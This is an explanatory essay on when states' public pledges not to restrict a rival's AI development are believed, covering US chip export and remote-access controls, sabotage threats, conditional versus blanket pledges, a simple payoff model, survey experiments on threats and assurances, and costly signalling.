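# Public pledges not to restrict a rival state's AI development, and when they are believed

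## What states pledge when they promise not to restrict a rival's AI

On 19 November 2026 US President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, China, that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for artificial intelligence in general. The remark clearly rules out American consent to international rules on AI, but it is unclear whether it also rules out American pressure on Chinese AI. It does not mention computer chips or sabotage, and days earlier the US Commerce Department had moved to stop companies from China and some other countries from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, a step it announced in the Bureau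 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A state can hold back another state's AI development in several ways, and it can promise publicly not to use them. Political scientists call such a promise an assurance, meaning a statement that one state will not harm another, either unconditionally or if the other meets some condition. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, called assurances perhaps the least studied of the strategies states use to influence one another's security policy, and noted that governments had used them widely only in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the concepts below therefore come from nuclear diplomacy and need some adjustment to fit AI.

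### Denial, damage and limits

The most familiar way to restrict a rival's AI is to deny it the chips, rented computing power (cloud computing) or finished AI models it needs to build AI. Governments do this with export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling or supplying goods to named countries or buyers. The US bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), but Chinese buyers can still get a second-tier chip, Nvidia's H200, under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A promise not to deny a rival these inputs would concern controls like these.

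A state can also damage a rival's projects. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses large military strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. Everyone would notice a missile strike on a data centre, but the other methods may stay hidden, so a promise not to use them is harder to check than a promise about exports. A government can read a rival's export rules on the day they appear, but it may never learn whether a failed cooling system was an accident. The 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening this sort of sabotage.

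A state can also promise never to enforce limits on how far AI development may go. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced AI projects and stop dangerous ones, leading eventually to a worldwide halt. A state that made such a promise would be agreeing not to police an arrangement like this. Trump's APEC remark comes closest to this kind of promise, though he framed it as opposition to rules and made no commitment to China.

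A limit such as an agreed halt would stop American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, whereas denial through an export ban slows only the country it targets. The two overlap when a limit has to be enforced, because a government would probably enforce it by denial or damage. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could use controls on specialised chips to maintain a long moratorium, and they describe a separate scenario in which countries hold AI at safe levels by threatening to sabotage one another.

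A government that promises only not to enforce limits on a rival's AI can still withhold chips and say it is protecting its commercial or military lead. If it gives up chip controls altogether, it also loses one of the less violent ways to enforce a limit later.

### Why chips and data centres are the pressure points

Much of what goes into AI is hard to keep from another country. Ideas spread through publications and through people who change jobs. A trained model is a set of files, and nobody can recall it once its developer has released it openly. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical goods. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of them, as Barnett and Scher point out, and somebody has to make, ship, and install them in buildings with a large supply of electricity. A government can refuse to ship the chips, or it can find the building and, in the worst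 case, attack it. Barnett and Scher conclude that AI projects are at present probably both easy to detect and vulnerable to sabotage, but warn that this could change.

A company can use advanced chips without owning them, though. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains what lawyers call remote access, in which a customer rents the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre. Earlier American guidance had put this service outside export controls because no hardware, software or technology passes to the customer. A Chinese firm could therefore rent the use of chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home.

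Under the rule of November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, well below the many thousands that frontier training takes. A foreign data centre also needs authorisation if it later starts using chips it has already installed to serve such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

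If the US had promised "not to tighten chip exports to China" before the rule, it could have kept that promise in full and still cut Chinese companies off from most of the computing power they rented, even though the promise would have sounded comprehensive.

A government can locate a rival's data centre without knowing what the rival is doing there. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast nuclear technology, which has observable facilities and a narrow range of uses, with AI, whose civilian and military forms are deeply intertwined and often work in the same way. A promise to exempt only civilian AI from restrictions would therefore be very hard to apply. The value of a promise to keep selling chips depends on how badly the rival needs them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200 chips while it built up its own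 chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

### From a remark to a treaty clause

The loosest form of promise is a remark by a leader. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported that on 24 September 2026, before a meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. That could mean no new rules for AI companies or, on a more strained reading, no new chip controls. Trump did not say how long this would last or what would count as breaking his word, so Chinese officials would have little to hold him to.

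Agreements that two leaders reach in private talks can be almost as loose. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The agreement concerns the use of AI, not restrictions on a rival, but a promise about chips could take the same form, and outsiders would have to rely on one official's account.

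A formal declaration at least fixes the wording of a pledge. The best-known examples are the negative security assurances that accompany the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states with nuclear weapons pledge not to use them, or threaten to use them, against states without them. Knopf records that the states without nuclear weapons asked for these pledges but did not always get them in as strong a form as they wanted. Governments receiving such pledges evidently care about their form as well as their content.

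A government can also suspend an existing measure for a fixed time. Suppose it suspends a licence requirement on certain chips for twelve months. The rival gets something tangible, since shipments can start at once. But the requirement returns automatically when the year is up unless somebody acts to extend the suspension.

Declining to enforce a measure is different again, because it may have no end date. The Bureau of Industry and Security had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export regulations that the Biden administration published in January 2025. The bureau had not promised to forgo other restrictions, and in November 2026 it repealed the rule in the same document that introduced the controls on remote access.

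A clause in a treaty or other written agreement can do more than any of these, because both sides agree on what each may do and can add terms on duration, inspection and withdrawal. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) points to the two Koreas' 2018 military agreement, which provided for no-fly zones, the removal of guard posts on both sides and rules for ships in disputed waters. A comparable clause on AI might name the facilities that neither side will attack, or the types of chip that one side will keep selling.

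### Blanket and conditional pledges

A promise of restraint can be blanket or conditional. A blanket pledge holds whatever the rival does. For example, a state might say, "We will not attack your data centres, however powerful the AI you train in them." A conditional pledge holds only while the rival keeps to a stated limit. The state might instead say, "We will not attack your data centres as long as you train no model above the size we have agreed."

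In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection, and the United States and five other powers offered relief from sanctions in return. Pauly examines the case in his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Its introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, explains that a threat must be conditional to change behaviour, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point decades earlier, in a passage Knopf quotes about a gunman's warning: "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't."

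A threat also contains a promise, often unspoken, that a state which complies will not be punished anyway. Pauly calls this promise coercive assurance. A conditional pledge about AI becomes a coercive assurance when the state that makes it also threatens to act if the rival crosses the limit. A state can also make a conditional pledge without a threat. For example, a government might promise to keep selling chips while a rival observes some safety standard, and leave open what it would do otherwise.

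A conditional pledge requires more of both sides than a blanket one, because someone has to define the limit and the parties need a way to verify that each is keeping to the agreement. A blanket pledge is easier to announce because it needs no limit, but it leaves the state that gives it with less to bargain with.

### What an assurance is not

The word "assurance" is ambiguous because governments use it for promises to allies as well as to rivals. In a 2001 defence review, the George W. Bush administration listed "assuring" allies among its goals, meaning that the US would stand by them. That kind of promise is better called a guarantee. According to The National Interest's *America's Delicate Dance Between Deterrence and Assurance*, allies usually receive promises to do something, and adversaries receive promises not to do something threatening. An American promise to help Japan if somebody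 attacked its data centres would therefore be a guarantee, while a promise to China not to attack Chinese ones would be an assurance.

Reassurance is broader than either. A state that offers it tries to persuade an adversary that it has no aggressive intentions in general, which may take many small steps and no specific promise. In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a modest concession, carry it out and invite the other to reply in kind. If the other side exploits the concession, the first retaliates and then tries again. Coercive assurance does not require such goodwill. Pauly stresses that a state can openly threaten another and still need it to believe that complying will keep it safe.

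Pauly also separates assurances from inducements, which are offers of a benefit. For AI chips, the distinction depends on what China can already buy. If it can already buy H200s, a promise not to stop the sales is an assurance. An offer to allow sales of a better chip that the US now bans is an inducement, even though an official might describe both as "not restricting" Chinese AI.

A government's refusal to limit its *own* AI is the statement most easily mistaken for an assurance to a rival. In September 2026 Trump said that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes", and that it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He made no promise to China in these remarks. If anything, a Chinese planner who took him at his word would expect the chip controls to stay, since they help preserve the US lead.

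### Calming a rival or freeing it

If a government makes a real promise of restraint and its rival believes it, the rival may calm down. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders who fear that a competitor is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI may attack first, even if the fear is mistaken. A state that expects such an attack has reason to hide and harden its facilities and to threaten retaliation. It may also hurry to finish its AI before the attack comes. A promise not to attack removes part of the reason for these measures.

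The same promise may lead a rival to ignore the limit if it was holding back only because it expected to lose its chip supply or data centres for going too far. Knopf describes the general problem in his account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others into arming. Restraint can keep that spiral from starting, but a state with aggressive aims may mistake it for weakness. A government that makes a conditional pledge is trying to reassure a fearful rival without encouraging an aggressive one. This works only if the rival believes that the government will keep its promise while the rival stays within the limit and carry out its threat if the rival exceeds it.

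## How a pledge of restraint enters the rival's decision

A rival deciding whether to respect a limit on AI has to weigh the risk of losing its chip supply or its data centres if it exceeds the limit against the risk of losing them even if it complies. A threat makes exceeding the limit worse for the rival, and a promise of restraint should make complying better.

The gunman's warning about one more step illustrates the same point. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added that a coercer may need to assure a victim of what it does not want from him, as well as tell him what it does want. He thought governments put a lot of effort into telling an adversary what they would do if it misbehaved, and much less into telling it what would satisfy them.

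In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make it do something. Both need an assurance, but a deterrent assurance is easier to believe. As long as the adversary stays where it is and nobody shoots, it can see that the other side is keeping its word. A state that tells an adversary to move back a mile must also persuade it that there will be no demand for a second mile, and Schelling thought little besides a long record of keeping such promises could show this in advance.

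The same difference would arise with AI. An American demand that Chinese laboratories not train models above a certain size is deterrence if none has yet done so. A demand that China switch off a data centre already in use is compellence, and it would give Chinese officials more reason to wonder what Washington would ask for next.

### When compliance pays

Four quantities are enough to describe the rival's choice. Let *v* be what the rival gains by exceeding the limit and *c* what it would lose if punished, in the same units. Let *p* be the probability of punishment if the rival defies the limit, and *q* the probability of the same punishment if it complies. Both probabilities are the rival's own estimates, because it acts on what it believes.

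- If the rival defies the limit, it gains *v* and expects to lose *pc*, which leaves *v* − *pc*.
- If it complies, it gains nothing and still expects to lose *qc*, which leaves −*qc*.

The rival does better by complying when −*qc* > *v* − *pc*. Adding *pc* to both sides gives the condition in its simplest form:

(*p* − *q*)*c* > *v*

The rival's decision depends on the gap between how likely it thinks punishment is if it defies the limit and how likely if it complies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose exceeding the limit is worth 3 to the rival, punishment would be a loss of 10, and it puts the chance of punishment for defiance at 0.6. If it puts the chance of punishment after compliance at only 0.1, defiance raises its expected loss from punishment by 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is more than the 3 it would gain, so it complies. If it puts the chance of punishment after compliance at 0.4,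 defiance raises the expected loss by only 2, so it defies the limit, even though it finds the threat just as believable.

A state can therefore make its threat more believable but get less compliance. Suppose it develops better tools for sabotage, and the rival raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 but also raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.6, because it now expects the state to use the tools regardless. The left side drops from 5 to 2. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. A harsher punishment does not help either once *p* and *q* are equal, because *c* is multiplied by zero.

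Schelling admitted that he sometimes used vague threats of anger on his own children, and that one such threat failed when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." The existing US ban on selling China the most advanced chips has the same flaw. China faces this punishment whether or not it respects a limit on AI (*p* and *q* both equal 1), so the ban gives it no reason to comply. The United States could still threaten to cut off the H200s that China is able to buy, but it could use the banned chips only as an inducement, by offering to sell them.

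Governments have acted on this sort of reasoning. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites the political scientist Wolford's account of why Germany resumed submarine attacks on American ships in 1917. In his account, German leaders had come to think that the US would enter the First World War anyway, because it had lent so much money to Germany's enemies, so holding back would gain them little. The paper also quotes Tariq Aziz, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, who complained to United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it carried out 20% or 70% of what they asked. Some evidence suggests that Saddam also expected other powers to restrain the US, so the Iraqi case may involve a low *p* as well as a high *q*.

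A rival may put *q* above zero even if it trusts the other government's intentions. If American analysts cannot tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, they may recommend sabotaging a project within the limit. Better verification would lower *q* by preventing such mistakes. It would also raise *p*, because cheating would be easier to detect.

The inequality simplifies the choice by treating it as a single decision and assuming that the rival cares only about average outcomes. It also assumes that the punishment is the same whether the rival defies the limit or complies, which is often wrong. A rival might expect a military strike, a loss of 10, if it defies, but only tighter chip controls, a loss of 4, if it complies. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.4, the expected loss is 6 from defiance and 1.6 from compliance. The difference of 4.4 is more than the 3 it would gain by defying,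 so it complies. A promise not to attack a compliant rival may therefore be enough, even if the rival expects some economic pressure to continue.

### What each kind of pledge changes

A conditional pledge that the rival understands and believes lowers *q* but does not change *p*. A blanket pledge that the rival believes lowers both. The table below uses the same invented numbers, with a gain of 3 from exceeding the limit and a loss of 10 from being punished.

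| What the rival believes | *p* | *q* | Expected result if it defies | Expected result if it complies | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, with little faith in restraint | 0.6 | 0.4 | −3 | −4 | Defies |
| Threat and conditional pledge | 0.6 | 0.1 | −3 | −1 | Complies |
| Blanket pledge | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Defies |

Under the blanket pledge, punishment drops out of the comparison altogether. The rival still sees a small risk of it, but the risk is the same either way, so it exceeds the limit if it gains anything at all by doing so. (A rival that wants the limit for its own safety may gain nothing, and then the pledge does no harm.)

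The blanket pledge is also the one the rival likes best. Its payoff is 2.5, compared with −1 under the conditional pledge and −3 if it does not believe the US will show restraint. China would therefore have good reason to welcome a blanket pledge and object to a conditional one, so Washington could learn little from China's reaction about which pledge supported a limit.

A conditional pledge can fail if the rival takes it as a sign of general reluctance to act. Suppose *q* falls to 0.1 as intended, but *p* also falls, from 0.6 to 0.35. The left side of the inequality is now 2.5, so the rival defies the limit. A state making such a pledge probably needs to repeat the threat alongside it, even though this makes the message less friendly.

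### How a believed promise calms a rival

A pledge can also change how much a rival spends on protecting itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state complying with a limit could spend 1 to bury or hide its main AI project, which would halve the risk of a successful attack. Such an attack would do 10 in damage. If the state puts the risk at 0.4, protecting the project cuts its expected loss from 4 to 2, a saving of 2, so it spends the 1. If it puts the risk at 0.1, protection would save only 0.5, so it leaves the project as it is. Protection is worthwhile only if the state puts the risk above 0.2.

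The two kinds of pledge are equally useful for this purpose, because either one brings *q* below 0.2 and a complying rival cares only about *q*. But a blanket pledge also takes away the rival's reason to respect the limit, and someone who judged the pledge by whether the rival stopped building bunkers could easily think it had worked.

Fear can also make a rival hurry to finish its AI. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects a surprise attack anyway has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner.

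The timing of a pledge matters because hiding a project protects a rival whether or not it keeps the limit. Suppose a rival moves its project into a bunker before the other state makes a believable conditional pledge. The bunker halves both risks, cutting *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.05. The left side of the inequality is now 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 the rival gains by exceeding the limit. The same pledge would have secured compliance if the project had still been in the open.

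The option of building a bunker weakens the pledge even before the rival starts digging. If the rival builds one at a loss of 1 and then defies the limit, its expected payoff is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, the same as it gets by complying in the open when *q* is 0.1. The promise or the threat must therefore be slightly more convincing before the rival prefers to comply.

### Testing threats and assurances on the American public

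All these numbers are invented, and a government's beliefs about *p* and *q* are hard to observe. Cebul and colleagues measured something close to both in a survey experiment. In March 2018 they presented a fictional crisis to a nationally representative sample of 1,028 US citizens and asked each to imagine advising the president.

The crisis takes place in 2025. A fictional Chinese president demands that the US recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited group that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the US refuses, he says, China is prepared to take "more active measures", which the president's experts interpret as harassing and possibly fighting American patrols near China. He also gives a rather vague assurance that he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

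Cebul and colleagues then varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the US did. Separately, all respondents read that China and Vietnam had divided another disputed island group in 2020. Some read that China had kept to the deal since, and others that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Keeping to the deal represented a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of honouring past settlements and not pressing compliant states for more.

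Respondents rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the US refused the demand (corresponding to *p*) and how likely it was to do so later if the US gave in (corresponding to *q*). They also chose among four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans would die. The table gives the average change in each answer. A higher figure for the assurance means that respondents trusted it more, and so a lower *q*.

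| What respondents read about China | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | +0.397 | −0.181 | −0.184 |
| Record of restraint | −0.005 (no significant effect) | +0.340 | −0.287 |

Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable. Cebul and colleagues had predicted this because a stronger state has better odds in any later fight, and so more reason to make further demands. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. In a simulation based on the full results, such a record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

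Power still reduced resistance on balance, because it strengthened the threat more than it damaged the assurance. But the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for greater power to make the threat more convincing. If a threat is already believable, as many American threats may be, Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power may add little to it and do more damage to the assurance.

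Cebul and colleagues also tried to trace how each fact affected resistance. Chinese power made people readier to give in through its effect on their belief in the threat, but readier to resist through its effect on their belief in the assurance. This is what one would expect from the inequality, but the method assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both the beliefs and the choice, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule one out.

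The effects were real but modest. The record of restraint accounted for less than 2% of the variation in respondents' faith in the assurance, and about the same share for their willingness to resist. The least secure finding is that power damages assurances. After a strict correction for multiple tests, that effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the simplest comparison, though it reached significance once the analysis controlled for respondents' age, party and other characteristics.

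The averages also show how little respondents trusted the assurance. If both five-point scales run from 0 to 4, then without a record of restraint, people thought Chinese pressure was slightly more likely after a concession (about 2.3) than after a refusal (about 2.0). With the record, the two averages were almost equal, at just under 2. The gap was so small that the threat alone gave the average respondent no reason to concede. Some people may have thought the islands were not worth a fight, and "at a later date" may have made them think of a longer period.

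### What the experiment leaves open about AI

Officials make these decisions, not ordinary citizens, and Cebul and colleagues expect officials to think further ahead and so to worry more about what happens after a concession. As a rough check, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, the record of restraint reduced resistance by about 50% more than in the full sample, while Chinese power had no significant effect on resistance. Both results fit the idea that people who think strategically care more about assurances. But the small group makes the estimates imprecise, and college graduates over 40 are a poor substitute for Chinese security officials.

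The survey also put Americans on the receiving end of a Chinese threat, whereas most of the AI pledges at issue would go from Washington to Beijing. The same reasoning may well apply in both directions, but the survey cannot confirm that.

Cebul and colleagues varied China's past conduct and power but gave every respondent the same Chinese promise of peaceful relations. Their results suggest that a good record makes a promise more believable, but they cannot show whether making a promise helps at all, or whether a conditional pledge works better than a blanket one.

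Giving up a claim to islands is also a single, visible act. A state that accepts a limit on AI has to keep complying, often where nobody can see, and may give up something worth far more to it than a few uninhabited islands. The respondents' experts also told them as fact that China had either kept its deal with Vietnam or tried to change it. Real officials have to judge a mixed record and may disagree about how to interpret it.

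### Resisting in order to deter the next demand

The political scientist Todd Sechser has a different explanation of why states refuse powerful challengers. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 41.4% of them. The rate was 36.2% when the challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target, and 59.6% when it spent less. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 attempts against states without them.

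Sechser warned that these raw comparisons are no substitute for an analysis that accounts for other factors. Strong states may, for example, pick harder fights. Still, the figures are difficult to reconcile with the idea that a more powerful state gets its way because its threats are more believable.

A state that gives in to a demand may look like an easy target and attract more demands. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a state may therefore refuse a demand it could otherwise accept. A challenger can make refusal less likely by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate how much their targets fear for their reputations. Sechser illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland.

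Seeming tough gives the rival a second gain from defiance, *r*, so it now complies only when (*p* − *q*)*c* > *v* + *r*. In the earlier illustration, with *q* at 0.1, the left side was 5 and *v* was 3, so the rival complied. If *r* is 2.5, the right side becomes 5.5 and the rival refuses, even though it believes it would be safe from punishment if it complied.

Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that a target refuses because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and so gains nothing by giving in. Their survey does not show which explanation is right, because a respondent who expected more Chinese pressure after a concession could have chosen to resist for either reason. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that challengers succeeded more often when something constrained their ability to make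 further challenges. That supports his argument, but Cebul and colleagues would predict the same result.

The disagreement affects what a pledge about AI should cover. If Cebul and colleagues are right, the rival mainly needs to believe that it will be safe if it complies. If Sechser is right, it also needs to believe that the limit will stay the same. A promise not to attack Chinese data centres that stay under an agreed size would not help much if Chinese officials expected the Americans to ask for half that size a year later.

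Cebul and colleagues suggest that this worry is greatest when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because a concession now shows how a state will behave next time. They have not tested the idea, but it seems to fit limits on AI well. The same negotiators can renegotiate a numerical ceiling on the size of training runs at any time. A pledge that also ruled out a lower ceiling for some years would probably reassure a rival more than a promise only not to punish it today.

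Other scholars blame the demands themselves. Sechser's summary of the debate in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* lists Phil Haun among those who think the US asks for too much, often a change of regime or valuable territory. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun traces many failures to a mismatch between demands and threats. A demand that endangers the target's survival makes *v* very large in the inequality.

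The gap between *p* and *q* is at most 1, so the left side of the inequality is at most *c*. A government that expects to gain more from exceeding the limit than it could lose from any punishment will exceed it, even when it fully believes both the threat and the promise. This would be a serious obstacle for AI limits if leaders came to see superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most intellectual tasks, as a matter of national survival.

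## What makes a promise of restraint believable

A promise to leave a rival's AI alone is what game theorists call cheap talk, because a government that plans to break the promise can make it as easily as one that plans to keep it. A rival can still learn something from cheap talk, though usually very little.

### How much a bare pledge tells a rival

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials think the United States is equally likely to be "restrained", meaning that it would leave a complying rival alone, or "unrestrained". Suppose too that 90% of restrained states and 80% of unrestrained ones would make a public pledge in the same position. Among 100 states of each kind, 90 restrained and 80 unrestrained ones would make the pledge. The officials should therefore raise their belief that the US is restrained only slightly when they hear it, from 0.5 to 90/170, or about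 0.53.

Suppose the US does something that 80% of restrained states would do but only 10% of unrestrained ones. The same calculation gives a probability of 80/90, or 0.89, that the US is restrained. Such an act is a costly signal, because a state that intended to break its word would lose too much by imitating it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts this in general terms:

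odds after the signal = odds before it × (share of restrained states that send it ÷ share of unrestrained states that send it)

The pledge multiplies the odds by 90/80, or about 1.1, and the act multiplies them by 8. If the officials were more suspicious and started at a belief of 0.2, the pledge would raise it to 0.22 and the act would raise it to 0.67.

This difference can decide whether a rival respects a limit. The rival in the earlier example gains 3 by exceeding the limit, would lose 10 if punished, and puts the chance of punishment for defiance at 0.6. It complies only if it puts the chance of being punished even if it complies, *q*, below 0.3. Suppose it expects a restrained state never to punish compliance and an unrestrained one to do so with probability 0.8. If it first considers the two kinds of state equally likely, *q* is 0.4 before any signal, 0.38 after the pledge and 0.09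 after the act, so only the act persuades it to comply.

The rival learns more if the US refuses to pledge than if it pledges. Only 10 of the restrained states would stay silent, compared with 20 of the unrestrained ones, so silence would lower the rival's belief that the US is restrained from 0.5 to 0.33. A government may therefore have to pledge just to avoid looking hostile.

The percentages depend on why governments make these pledges. A president who promises investors that nobody will hold back AI would probably say so whether or not he intended to restrict China's AI development, so the promise should hardly change what Chinese officials believe about his intentions.

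Statements that put nothing at stake for the speaker, known as "cheap talk", are sometimes effective. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, discusses a case in which Germany told Russia its position privately and in noncommittal terms. German leaders had not staked their reputation at home on the message and gave up nothing to send it, so the usual theories of how states convey their intentions do not explain the case well. Pauly also notes that a promise without a guarantee can produce more cooperation than no promise.

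### Costs paid now and costs paid later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can use costs to make a government's words more convincing. A leader can sink costs by spending money or effort immediately, for example by mobilising troops. A leader can also tie their own hands by arranging to be punished later if they break a commitment, usually by voters or other domestic critics.

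Fearon's example of troops fits threats better than promises of restraint. Mobilising an army is expensive, but it also makes an attack easier. A state that wants to show restraint needs to do something that is harder for a government planning to break its word than for an honest one.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost, distinguished by when a government bears them and whether its later conduct affects them. An instalment cost comes later, whatever the government does. A reducible cost comes immediately, but the government can recover it by keeping its word. The table gives hypothetical AI examples of all four kinds.

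| Kind of cost | When the government pays | A promise about chip exports | A promise about enforcing AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Build an inspection office to serve licensed Chinese buyers | Build a joint monitoring centre |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Sign a ten-year staffing contract for the office, with no right to cancel | Do the same for the monitoring centre |
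| Reducible | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its word | Leave a deposit with a third country, which returns it in stages while sales continue | Leave a deposit that it forfeits if it attacks a complying site |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Agree to compensate buyers if it revokes their licences | Promise voters publicly that it will not attack complying sites |

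Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. All four made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but when it was low, only the reducible cost did better than a signal that cost nothing. If governments react in the same way, a small gesture of goodwill on chips would be mostly wasted unless it took the form of a deposit. Quek acknowledges that earlier research on costly signals is mixed, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on one set of experiments.

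Companies can make a leader's promise more believable without any help from the government. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader's plain statement can reveal real intentions if competing firms make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. For example, an American chipmaker might build a production line for the Chinese market after a president promises steady sales. A president who made that promise while planning to stop the sales would be causing an American company to lose money. This would not work well at present, because China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy, so firms have little reason to invest.

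### Taking a risk to earn trust

A government can also show good faith by making itself vulnerable. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modeled states that mistrust each other and found that trustworthy ones can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trustworthy state would gain 6 from a lasting agreement on AI, and that an untrustworthy state, which intends to cheat, would gain 4 by getting its rival to lower its guard. Both would make a gesture that meant giving up 3, so the rival would learn nothing from it, and neither would make one that meant giving up 7. Only the trustworthy state would give up 5. A gesture therefore shows the rival which kind of state it faces only if making it means giving up between 4 and 6.

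If the cheat stood to gain 8, no gesture would work, because any sacrifice large enough to deter the cheat would also deter the trustworthy state. AI may well create this problem, since a government that thinks a few months' lead would give it a lasting military advantage would give up a great deal to mislead its rival.

The US might take such a risk with chip controls by approving sales of a better chip to China before China had accepted inspections. China could then use the chips to exceed the limit. With enforcement, the US might let Chinese inspectors into its own data centres first, although they could pass what they saw to people planning sabotage.

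*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, and the results strongly supported the direction of the effects it predicts. But the stakes in a laboratory game are far lower than in a contest over AI, so American and Chinese officials may be much less willing to take such risks than the participants were.

Real audiences may also discount friendly gestures. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that they took even a small mobilisation of another country's army as proof of hostility but doubted its conciliatory moves. If Chinese officials react the same way, one new chip restriction could outweigh the relaxation of several old ones. But Kim surveyed the public, and professional analysts may be less one-sided.

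### Giving up the means, or changing the law

The most drastic way to keep a promise is to give up the ability to break it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes Schelling's 1950s proposal that states could make commitments more believable by tying their own hands. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army shows the enemy that the army will not retreat.

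For chips, the nearest equivalent is to deliver a large stock in advance. The US can refuse to ship next year's chips, but it cannot easily take back those already running in Chinese data centres. It could also let Chinese engineers check that the chips have no remote off switch.

To enforce its pledge, a state could disband its sabotage-planning unit or destroy the unit's tools, but outsiders can't confirm that it has done so. Inspectors can verify that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching a government delete malicious software doesn't show that it kept no copy.

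A state that can no longer restrict its rival has in effect made a blanket pledge, even when the rival can check. If the state wants the rival to keep to a limit, it must hold something back, such as next year's chips.

A law or treaty can be more selective, restraining a state while preserving its threat against a rival that breaks the rules. Congress might bar new controls on a named class of chips unless inspectors reported that China had exceeded the limit. A treaty might place listed data centres off limits to attack and require a year's notice before either side withdrew. A later president could still seek to repeal the law, but would need the votes in Congress. The treaty's notice period would at least give the rival time to prepare.

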